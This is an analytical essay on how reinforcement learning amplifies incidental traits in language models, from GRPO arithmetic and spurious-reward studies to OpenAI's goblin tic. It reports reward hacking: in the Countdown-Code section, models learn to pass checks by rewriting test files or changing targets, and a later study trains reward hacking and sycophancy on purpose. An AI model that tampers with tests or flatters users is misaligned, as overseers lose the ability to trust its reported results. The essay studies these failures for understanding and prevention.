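Training pushes the feature up if it is more common among correct rollouts than among wrong ones. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts are correct, and gremlins appear in three of those and in one of the wrong ones. The sum is 8 × (3/8 − 1/8) = 2. If gremlins appear in two correct and two wrong rollouts, the sum is zero. Training keeps pushing up a feature that regularly accompanies correct answers, whether or not the feature helps produce them.

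Wrong answers are therefore useful in GRPO, because they help distinguish features that contribute to correctness from those that merely accompany it. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which discards the wrong rollouts and trains the model to imitate the correct ones in full, including any useless or mistaken steps. Their task was to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules, so a program could check every step. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning wrote many more invalid steps than the one trained with GRPO. A developer who reuses good rollouts as SFT examples could likewise train a model to imitate their incidental style.

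The two studies differ on whether RL can go beyond what a model already does. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies. In the string task, however, the model learned to combine several rules into a single step, such as replacing "bae" with "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". Such combinations did not occur in pretraining. They began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and overtook single-rule steps at about 12,500. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model had solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but after RL it could solve some of those problems within 16 attempts.

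The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. The model also learned one shortcut that neither its examples nor its RL problems had required, and applied it correctly on seven of nine test circuits. This qualifies the rule that reward cannot raise what never appears. The rollouts must contain the parts, but RL can combine them into something new if the result earns reward. The shortcuts helped because the model had a limited number of tokens in which to finish. A decorative phrase would not have this advantage under a reward that checks the answer.

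### A habit that grew under random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, with rewards decided by a coin toss instead of a check on its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a common benchmark, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for ordinary training with correct answers. When they rewarded only a particular set of wrong answers, accuracy still rose by 24.1 points.

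The model had a distinctive habit of writing its reasoning as Python code, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before RL and in about 90% or more after training with the various spurious rewards. Answers with code were correct more often (60.9%) than answers without it (28.0%). The same rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse.

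The result is surprising because a random reward is unrelated to style, so on average it should push code reasoning up as often as down. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the growth of code reasoning to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of each token. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can reach its lower limit but never its upper one, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping therefore cancels some of the downward pushes on that token and none of the upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both limits, so clipping can cancel pushes in either direction. Overall, clipping strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write.

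Other researchers dispute much of this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, lists two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with faulty rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers. The other explanation is that a strong enough model can improve under random rewards whatever its family, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

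Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more uniform. But they find that greater uniformity alone does not improve accuracy, and that benefits can appear without contamination. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores. They compare the accuracies reported in a list of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised figures, and argue that RL should at least outperform putting a few examples in the prompt. If an awkward prompt makes a model's starting score too low, some of the apparent gain from RL may only reverse that effect.

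Most of this dispute is about accuracy. Contamination could explain why scores rose, but it would not by itself explain why more answers contained code. That increase is more relevant here, and its cause is unresolved. If clipping is responsible, it should strengthen a useless habit as readily as a useful one, provided the habit is already common. It would not strengthen a trait that initially appears in one answer in a thousand.

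The starting model and the prompt also affect what random rewards do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards for 500 steps on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the questions came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. When two versions of the model received the same rollouts and random rewards, one changed more than the other. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward alone which habits a run will strengthen.

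### From 1.2% of the examples to almost every answer

The habit in Qwen2.5-Math was already common before RL, but in *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a rare behaviour. They gave models a puzzle, which was to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, along with a code file for the solution and another for the test that checks it. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by changing the files so that the test passed anyway. The researchers could always compute whether the solution was correct, but they did not use this in the reward.

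The researchers first trained eight models with RL alone, and only two learned to cheat. For the other six, they added an SFT stage with about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter examples, so the cheats stayed in and made up about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200).

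After SFT, the models still almost never cheated. Within 100 steps of RL, several had learned to exploit the test. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token, and 85% of the time with ordinary random sampling. Genuine success fell as cheating spread. Llama3.1-8B was given the same examples but hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

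A further experiment varied the share of cheats among 2,000 training examples, testing 5%, 10% and 20% for each of three small models. The higher the share, the sooner cheating increased under RL. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares, so the share affected only the speed. In the two Qwen models, the lowest share also led to a lower plateau, at about 19% in one and 40% in the other, compared with 45–52% for the higher shares. Because the total number of examples was the same each time, the share of cheats must have caused the difference.

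The SFT examples also seem to have influenced the form of the cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test with one that passed everything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from RL alone, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. If style works the same way, a handful of examples could determine which of many possible jokes a model repeats. But cheating raises reward far more than a joke normally would under a programmatic check, because it turns a reward of 0 into 1 on any puzzle the model cannot solve.

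Behaviour that RL has strengthened may also last. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that when RL reinforced a false fact the model had made up, later checkpoints recalled it about as well as before, even as they picked up new false facts. Adding a KL term to training did not solve the problem.

Some traces of unwanted data fade instead of growing. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of test questions near the start of a further 25 billion tokens of pretraining. The boost to test scores shrank as pretraining continued and could fall close to zero. They also suggest that RL can reduce the overestimates that such leaks cause. Their leaked questions came early in a long stage of pretraining, whereas the cheats came in the last stage before RL and were then directly rewarded.

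### What a reward model can favour

In all the experiments so far, a style had to accompany correct answers, exploit a faulty test or start out common to take over. But a reward model can score a style higher for no good reason. Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks where no program can check the result. This open model had already been through post-training and, at 35 billion parameters, is much larger than the models in most of the other experiments.

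In the first task, the model played a counsellor and wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The prompts came from 10,000 samples of real conversations, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second task, the model wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts, with a public reward model trained on people's choices between stories. Both runs lasted 200 steps. The researchers tracked the model's style on prompts it had not trained on, and measured quality with separate benchmarks scored by other language models.

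The counselling model came to start about 60% of its replies with "Okay". By the end of the fiction run, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about. Perhaps the people whose choices trained the reward model liked stories on a grand scale, but this is a guess. The fiction prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. The model named the forum in its reasoning, the private text that it writes before the story, in 1% of cases at the start and 59% at the end.

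The reward model never scored the reasoning, so the last result looks like spread, but it may be a more direct form of amplification. If thinking about the forum led to stories that the reward model scored highly, training would have reinforced the thought along with the story. Either way, a reward based only on the finished text can clearly change the reasoning that precedes it.

The reward model's scores kept rising throughout both runs, while quality rose and then fell. Counselling quality peaked at 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6 and ended at 3.37. Fiction quality fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest drop in counselling was on the criterion for natural language free of repeated phrases and templates, which fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 towards the end. Stopping at the peak would have avoided much of the damage, but a developer would have needed a measure other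 than the reward to identify the peak.

### Three attempts at a cure

The researchers' main aim was to find a remedy, and their attempts also help to establish the cause. In their method, called Dynalize, a second language model reads 32 recent rollouts every five steps and looks for bad habits in the ones that scored well. It describes each habit as a penalty, and a third model then checks every new rollout against the current list. The reward becomes

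$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 if it does not. Each habit costs half a point, which in the Bradley-Terry model is the difference between an even choice and a 62% preference.

| Training | Counselling: peak | Counselling: step 200 | Fiction: peak | Fiction: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
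| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With penalties, quality reached a higher peak and fell much less afterwards, even though the reward model gave the penalised policy lower scores. The language model that wrote the penalties had also judged the benchmarks, which might have biased the comparison. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and the advantage for the penalties was at least as large in both sets of ratings.

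Replies that began with "Okay" increased in the same way in both runs until the method added a penalty covering them in one run, after which the runs differed. This is close to ideal evidence for amplification, but the penalised run had other penalties too, and a penalty discourages a trait rather than merely ceasing to favour it.

The method found 20 habits in counselling and 15 in fiction, including several questions in one turn, unrequested explanations, excessive length and sentimental epilogues. At the end of training with the reward model alone, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits. The average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. With penalties, the average was below two. The instructions to the model that searched for these habits gave length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical examples, so it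 may have found those partly because the instructions named them, a problem that does not affect the count of "galactic".

One of the later penalties was for dashes that interrupt nearly every clause. The model that wrote this penalty had been told to report only habits of the higher-scoring replies. This modestly supports the conjecture in *The Last Fingerprint* that a learned reward can favour em dashes. However, the preferences here came from psychologists, and no one measured how much the dashes themselves added to the score.

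The second remedy was to train on longer conversations. A reward model given the policy's earlier replies might penalize repeating "Okay", so the researchers had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and averaged their scores. Quality still rose and then fell while the reward increased. Some of the same habits returned, including stacked questions and menus of options.

The third was to correct the reward model. From the rollouts, the researchers built about 15,000 new pairs in which a high-scoring response with none of the listed habits was preferred to a response with at least one. They trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so pairs. The policy exploited the new reward model too, and the benchmark score again declined, though the faults this time were mostly different. On the test set, the old reward model had agreed with the human choices 78.5%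 of the time and the new one 78.6%, so this standard measure did not show how either would affect a policy.

The failure makes sense because the new pairs teach the reward model only about habits that somebody has already noticed, while RL searches tens of thousands of rollouts for anything that scores well. Penalties during training have the advantage of adapting as the policy changes. They still take effect late, because the method can detect a habit only after it appears in several rollouts. They also require another model to judge every response.

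None of this measures the uplift of "Okay" or "galactic" directly. A direct test would score pairs of responses that differ only in the trait and compare the results with people's choices. OpenAI made a related comparison of scores when it looked for the source of the goblins in its models' responses. Without such a measurement, "Okay" may have become more common because it tended to open replies that the reward model scored highly for other reasons. The reward would still have caused the increase, but without favouring the word itself.

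### Where the winning styles came from

The experiments suggest that how much a trait adds to the reward matters more than the type of reward. Under random rewards, code reasoning went from 65% to about 90%, multiplying its odds by about five. Under a reward model, mentions of the forum went from 1% to 59%, multiplying their odds by about 140. Under a programmatic check, cheating went from almost nothing to 96% because it increased the reward so much. A verifiable reward is less likely to amplify incidental style because a joke or an opening word rarely changes whether the code runs.

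None of these studies shows that the trait that took over came from the experimenters. GPT-3.5 wrote the TinyGSM programs, and o4-mini supplied the cheats. The Qwen models already reasoned in code before Shao and colleagues trained them. "Okay" and "galactic" might reflect the tastes of the psychologists and readers from whom the two reward models learned, or accidents in that learning.

The experimenters' choices influenced the outcome. Zhao and colleagues changed which format took over by including eight copies of a collection instead of four, and Khalifa and colleagues let the cheats through by keeping every solution that passed the test. This fits the weak reading of developer origin. None of these experiments tested the strong reading, which would require varying whose writing or preferences the models learn from.

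## The goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

To find out why its models had a habit of mentioning goblins, OpenAI compared the scores of responses with and without the word, using data from the training of its commercial models. The comparison makes it likely that a reward amplified the habit. It is less clear how the habit spread to responses for users who had never asked for a nerdy assistant, because OpenAI published only part of the evidence needed to answer this.

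### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this very alarming at the time.

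The check was weak evidence on its own, because some words become more common between any two models, and these two were on the list because somebody had already noticed them. But the next increase was larger. Early in 2026, after the update to GPT-5.4, pants2, a user of the forum Hacker News, complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that ChatGPT now said "goblin" in almost every conversation, and in one case three times in four messages. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists other examples from users, including a "sensible little goblin" and a description of ovens as "filthy little goblins".

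OpenAI examined its traffic again and found that mentions of the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. It retired that personality in mid-March, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell.

GPT-5.5, released in April, never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the mentions as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the instruction against mentioning creatures.

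Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, provided some outside confirmation of the increase when it posted a plot of creature words in the GPT series, based on its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the time, quotes Arena's remark that it gave the models no instruction about gremlins. The increase therefore did not depend on the prompts that ChatGPT adds to a conversation.

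### How concentrated the goblins were

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other personalities together gave 97.5% of the responses and 33.3% of the mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses, and then one result by the other, gives

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}=\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78.$$

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

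OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly. That is reasonable, but the figure doesn't yet show that a reward was the cause. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, so it could have led the model to mention goblins even if training had never rewarded it for doing so.

A comparison with an earlier model helps to separate the prompt from the training. OpenAI's report includes a chart of how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under each personality. The magazine PC Gamer took these figures from OpenAI's chart:

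| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

If the factor of 78 describes GPT-5.4, the changes are in rates per response, and everything other than Nerdy rose as much as Default, then the gap in GPT-5.2 was 78 × 1.64/39.8, or about 3. If everything else instead rose as much as Friendly, the gap was about 7. So the Nerdy prompt probably drew out some extra goblins from the start, but most of the gap appeared between the two models. Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt in the meantime, something in training must have caused that increase.

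OpenAI's text gives no absolute rates, but the factor of 78 also sets a rough limit on how common goblins were outside Nerdy. Even if every Nerdy response had contained one goblin, an average of 1.3% of other responses would have contained one. At that rate, a conversation with ten responses would have about a 12% chance of containing a goblin. Someone who saw goblins in almost every conversation was therefore probably using Nerdy or chatting in a style that made goblins more likely.

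OpenAI attributes the fall in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking to the retirement of the Nerdy personality. If Nerdy's users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins at the average rate for those personalities, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. Retiring a personality changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights the same, so the fall confirms that the prompt mattered but doesn't show whether the reward did.

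### What the reward scored higher

The most direct evidence about the reward comes from outputs generated during RL. OpenAI used Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because requests for fantasy stories might produce both more goblins and higher scores than requests for tax advice. A comparison across tasks would then make the words seem to raise scores even if they did not.

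The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave outputs that mentioned creatures a higher score in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the reward did not affect mentions of creatures, and each dataset independently had an equal chance of a positive or negative uplift, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to arise by chance. This calculation favours OpenAI's explanation, since the datasets may overlap and the company examined several rewards before picking out this one. However, OpenAI already suspected the personality training, so it had a prior reason to examine this reward.

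The 76.2% figure measures how consistent the uplift was, not how large. It would be the same whether the reward scored goblins 0.001 points higher in those datasets or a full point higher. By the odds formula, if a single run under a KL penalty had caused the whole 39.8-fold increase, and goblins had remained fairly rare, the uplift would have been about 3.7β, since $e^{3.7}$ is about 40. With β at 0.01, that is less than 0.04 points. OpenAI has not published β or the number of runs, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the bias need not have been large.

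It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. Responses with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI does not report testing this, for example by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in each response and scoring it again. The word would become more common either way, because training amplifies words that regularly accompany high scores. The distinction matters for prevention, however, because if the reward favoured a broader style of joke, another stock joke could replace the goblins. If it favoured only the creatures, removing that preference should be enough.

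OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures, or who or what gave the scores. Mother Jones describes rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions none, and a language model could equally have judged the responses against a description of the persona. Before OpenAI published its report, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of raters had liked goblins and that training had exaggerated their taste. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* later said he was right. The report supports his guess about training but contains nothing about raters who liked goblins.

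A reply to pants2 suggested another explanation. Engineers already speak of gremlins in a machine, and such metaphors may be an efficient way for a model to explain messy systems, because one word conveys hidden, unpredictable trouble. This might explain why "gremlin" suits talk about software, but not why the percentage increase was about 61 times as large under Nerdy as under Default, since users of both must have asked about plenty of messy systems. Whether the habit came from nerd culture is a separate question.

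### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the suspect reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so the reward could not directly explain goblins elsewhere. To see whether the style was transferring, the company tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

Suppose that goblins start in 2% of responses with the Nerdy prompt and 0.02% without it, and that training makes them five times as common in both cases, so they end at 10% and 0.1%. In absolute terms, almost the whole increase is under Nerdy, and other users would hardly notice a change. But we would expect equal proportional increases if training strengthened a single tendency shared by both conditions. An update that adds the same amount to a word's log-odds under every prompt multiplies the word's odds by the same factor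 under each.

Tracking how often a model mentions goblins during RL is also better than comparing releases, because it rules out causes that acted only before RL began. New pretraining text might explain why a later model starts RL mentioning goblins more often, but not why the rate rises during RL.

It does not rule out a second cause acting at the same time. The Nerdy reward stood out in the audit, but OpenAI doesn't report that the other rewards were neutral. If a general reward for warm or vivid answers also slightly favoured goblins, ordinary amplification would have made them more common without the Nerdy prompt, and the two lines could have risen together. Andy Ayrey, also quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, suspected heavy RL on code, where good engineers call strange behaviour "cursed" and a model might develop the idea into a wider tic. That would be a shared cause, but it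 would not by itself explain why Nerdy had so many more goblins than the rest.

A control run without the Nerdy reward could distinguish between these explanations. Transfer would be the explanation if mentions of goblins in responses without the Nerdy prompt stayed at their base rate, while a rise would mean another reward was responsible. OpenAI reports no such run. Outsiders can test this idea only on smaller models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses both the Nerdy prompt and the Codex ban as test prompts in work of this kind.

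The figures for released models don't fit well with an equal proportional rise in Nerdy and Default. If the habit had transferred fully from Nerdy to Default, Default should also have mentioned goblins about 40 times as often in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. It mentioned them 1.6 times as often, and Efficient and Professional mentioned them less often than before. This may be because the tasks used in training differ from what users ask, because the samples without the Nerdy prompt included other playful personalities, or because later training reduced the habit more in Default than in Nerdy. OpenAI does not discuss the difference.

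The released models are better evidence of what users saw. Quirky ranked ahead of Friendly, and Friendly ahead of Default, which suggests that the habit spread most to prompts that also asked for a lively tone. But the same order could arise without any transfer from Nerdy if OpenAI trained Quirky and Friendly with separate rewards that favoured similar jokes.

### The loop through training data

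A model can also pass on a habit through its own writing. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the responses that score well contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers use rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

Imitation alone would not make goblins more common, since it reproduces a habit at about the rate in the examples. The loop raises the rate if the reward acts again in each cycle, or if developers select examples by their score and so pick a disproportionate number with goblins. If RL made the word four times as common in each cycle and SFT passed on the new rate unchanged, a starting rate of 0.1% would rise to 0.4% after one cycle, 1.6% after two and about 6% after three.

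Reusing responses can also lead the next model to mention goblins outside the Nerdy persona. If developers keep the Nerdy prompt with a reused response, SFT mostly teaches the model to mention goblins when it sees that prompt, but if they remove it, the response becomes an example of how to answer any user. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompt. It also mentions that the habit could spread through preference data, since a reward model trained on such data might come to favour goblins under any prompt.

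OpenAI found evidence for the loop when it searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, where many examples contained "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also turned up other tic words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which explains the list of creatures in the Codex instruction. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

"Many" is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset or a count for an earlier model. But even a small share might have been enough. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, cheats made up only 1.2% of the SFT examples and became dominant once a reward favoured them. The timing also fits, since the increase under the default personality was modest in GPT-5.4, and the creatures became a general problem in GPT-5.5, whose SFT data contained them.

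But we can't tell from GPT-5.5 which route was more important. OpenAI started training it before finding the cause, so its RL may also have included the Nerdy reward, even though it launched without that personality. To measure the contribution of the examples, OpenAI would have needed to train one version on the original SFT data and another on the same data with the creatures removed, then compare them before any further RL. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes, but OpenAI writes more cautiously that later training "can spread or reinforce" a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse the outputs.

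### Goblins before GPT-5.1

Some readers of OpenAI's report thought it had missed the real origin of the goblins. In September 2025, about two months before GPT-5.1 came out, Willison (2025) called the model a goblin in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*. He had asked it about a restaurant in Exeter that seemed to be dug into a cliff, and it ran one search after another. He chose the word because the model was industrious, not quite human and not entirely trustworthy. Willison is a widely read and nerdy writer, so these readers suggested that later models had learned the word from him.

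In the post, a person applies the word to a model, and none of the ChatGPT answers that Willison quotes mention goblins. The suggestion also doesn't fit the dates. The reader who proposed it on a forum withdrew it after learning that people had noticed goblins in April 2025. OpenAI concedes that the pattern may have started before November and links to a Reddit thread as a possible earlier example.

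Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a more precise record, based on a language blogger's search of old conversations. "Gremlin" first appears there on 23 November 2024, in an answer from GPT-4o. It returns on 23 March 2025 and is frequent in March and April. "Goblin" first appears on 27 March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o, although the conversation no longer loads. The blogger had assumed that OpenAI intended the habit to make ChatGPT sound young and relatable.

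One person's chats cannot establish how common the words were overall, but they show that the words were in use more than five months before Willison's post, and before OpenAI's first recorded increase. This fits OpenAI's account and even supports it, because RL can only reinforce outputs that a model already produces, such as an occasional gremlin in casual chat. But the Nerdy reward of 2026 cannot be the full explanation, because something had already made gremlins frequent in that blogger's chats in early 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the cause was an earlier reward, new text from social media or the blogger's own way of writing.

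Ace Linguist also saw the creatures in casual conversations, but never in Codex, where the blogger always wrote in an authoritative voice. This matches the low figures for Professional and Efficient and may partly explain why some people saw goblins constantly and others not at all.

### Outsiders who found few goblins

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt of about an hour to reproduce the habit, made before OpenAI had explained it. Five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, answered each question ten times without a system prompt and ten times with the one from Codex. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 wrote "giraffe" all 20 times. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in two of the 50 answers without a system prompt and in none of the 50 with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.2 produced the word most readily, giving "goblin"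 in eight of ten answers when asked for a favourite word that starts with G and ends with N.

The author took the results as evidence against an artefact of training on human feedback, since such an artefact should have shown up. The author leaned slightly towards another explanation, a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. But OpenAI's report soon afterwards pointed to reward training.

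The experiment missed the tic for two reasons. Most of its questions asked about goblins or other creatures literally, but the tic was a metaphor that appeared in answers about other things, such as contracts and ovens. A model's choice of favourite word may have nothing to do with how it describes a bug. Ten answers are also too few to detect a modest rate. If GPT-5.5 had mentioned goblins in 1% of answers, there would have been a 90% chance of seeing none in ten.

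Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 called goblins "bad" in all ten answers to a question that allowed only "good" or "bad". With the Codex prompt, which includes the ban on mentioning goblins, it called them "good" in all ten. GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers to ten. The ban itself is unlikely to explain the change. According to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), a blog post about the ban, the same prompt tells Codex to have a "vivid inner life". That might favour a whimsical answer, and it also means that GPT-5.5 in Codex had a persona prompt, though not the Nerdy one.

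### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the persona, which removed the prompt that had produced most of the goblins. In training, it removed the reward that favoured them and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was already trained, so OpenAI could only add an instruction to the Codex prompt. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* quotes that part of the prompt, where OpenAI also tells the model to match the tone of its final answer to its personality.

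PC Gamer's writer called the instruction a band-aid and doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. This is fair for GPT-5.5, because an instruction suppresses the word but leaves the tendency in the weights. OpenAI published a short command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from the Codex instructions and starts the model without them. The criticism is weaker for later models, since removing the reward addresses the cause OpenAI identified.

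Riedl told Northeastern Global News (2026) that retiring Nerdy was a quick fix. He expected similar behaviour to slip through again as companies hurry to release models, perhaps next time with something much more harmful than goblins. OpenAI also fixed the reward and filtered the data, and says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing model behaviour. But the reward and data fixes were specific to creatures and would not stop a reward from favouring some other joke.

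Nobody seems to have published figures on how often GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 mentions goblins, so outsiders cannot tell how well the changes worked. Even if a model never mentioned them, that would not show which change was responsible, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time.

In August 2026, users complained about a different habit, swearing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes ChatGPT using the f-word in a casual chat about an anime series before the writer had, though he had written "God damn". His colleagues and users in two Reddit threads reported the same. These are anecdotes, with no count or known link to a reward, so it is too early to treat the swearing as another case like the goblins.

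### A small case of proxy optimisation

Some commentators see the goblins as a harmless example of a danger that AI researchers have long discussed. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a powerful machine told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. They argue that in both cases designers specify a narrow target, optimisation produces behaviour that meets the target but isn't what they wanted, and that behaviour continues where the target was never meant to apply. OpenAI wanted an engaging personality, its reward favoured creature metaphors, and goblins appeared in answers to people who had never selected the Nerdy personality.

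On this view, the case is important because a reward and a set of weights shared between prompts were enough to produce it. The economist Joshua Gans has objected to the paperclip story that a machine would have to improve itself to gain that much power. It would then face its own problem of controlling a more powerful successor, and so would have reason to hold back. Such reasoning could not have prevented the goblins, because no strategy was involved.

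The goblins are a limited analogy for the paperclip machine, which is dangerous because it pursues a goal, plans, gathers resources and resists correction. There is no sign that GPT-5.5 wanted to mention goblins or acted to keep doing so, and OpenAI could retire the persona, delete the reward and filter the data without the model resisting. The case supports the claim that optimisation can settle on an unintended proxy and, more tentatively, the claim that the resulting behaviour can spread. It offers no evidence about whether a more capable system would develop goals or defend them.

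An overused noun is about as easy to detect as an unintended behaviour can be, because a text search can count it. A reward could just as well make a model slightly too confident or change how often it uses a tool, and searching for a word would not reveal either change. Even with the goblins, OpenAI had counts showing an increase in November 2025 but traced it to a reward only after the release of GPT-5.4.

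## Experiments on how a rewarded trait spreads

To test spread directly, researchers would reward a harmless tic under only one persona prompt, count how often it appears under other prompts throughout training, and compare the results with a control run that never rewards it. No one seems to have published this experiment. The closest experiments either teach a trait through supervised fine-tuning or use reinforcement learning to reward cheating rather than style. They suggest that a trait spreads further when a model learns it under an ordinary prompt than under an unusual persona. Later models mostly inherit a habit at its existing strength, unless a new reward strengthens it.

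### From one prompt to another

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* describes the most systematic of these studies. The researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer thousands of varied questions as a nerdy mentor who must always mention a goblin. They kept the answers that mentioned one and used them for supervised fine-tuning, training a separate model under each of 15 system prompts. One prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", another was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and others described characters such as a merchant and an angel. They did the same for three other behaviours: short reasoning, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) and reward hacking in code. The 15 prompts, four behaviours and two starting models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) gave 120 fine-tuned models.

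Their measure of spread is called narrowness. It is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts, leaving out any that ask for the behaviour:

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}B_i.$$

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt, and in 10%, 5% and 0% under three other prompts. The average of those three is 5%, so the narrowness is 60 − 5 = 55 points. If the three rates were 55%, 50% and 45%, the narrowness would be 10 points. Low narrowness means the habit has spread widely, provided it is common under the training prompt.

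The results covered nearly this whole range. Llama trained as "a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts, a narrowness of 9.6. Training under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt gave a narrowness of 61.9, and goblins hardly appeared under other prompts.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona, the character it adopts without an added system prompt. They ran 10,000 pieces of web text through the untrained model under each prompt and averaged its internal activations at the last input token. The distance between this average and the one for the default prompt predicted narrowness fairly well, with an average correlation across the four behaviours of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly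 half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. These correlations, based on only 15 prompts per behaviour, are strong enough to rank prompts by risk but not to predict how often a tic will appear.

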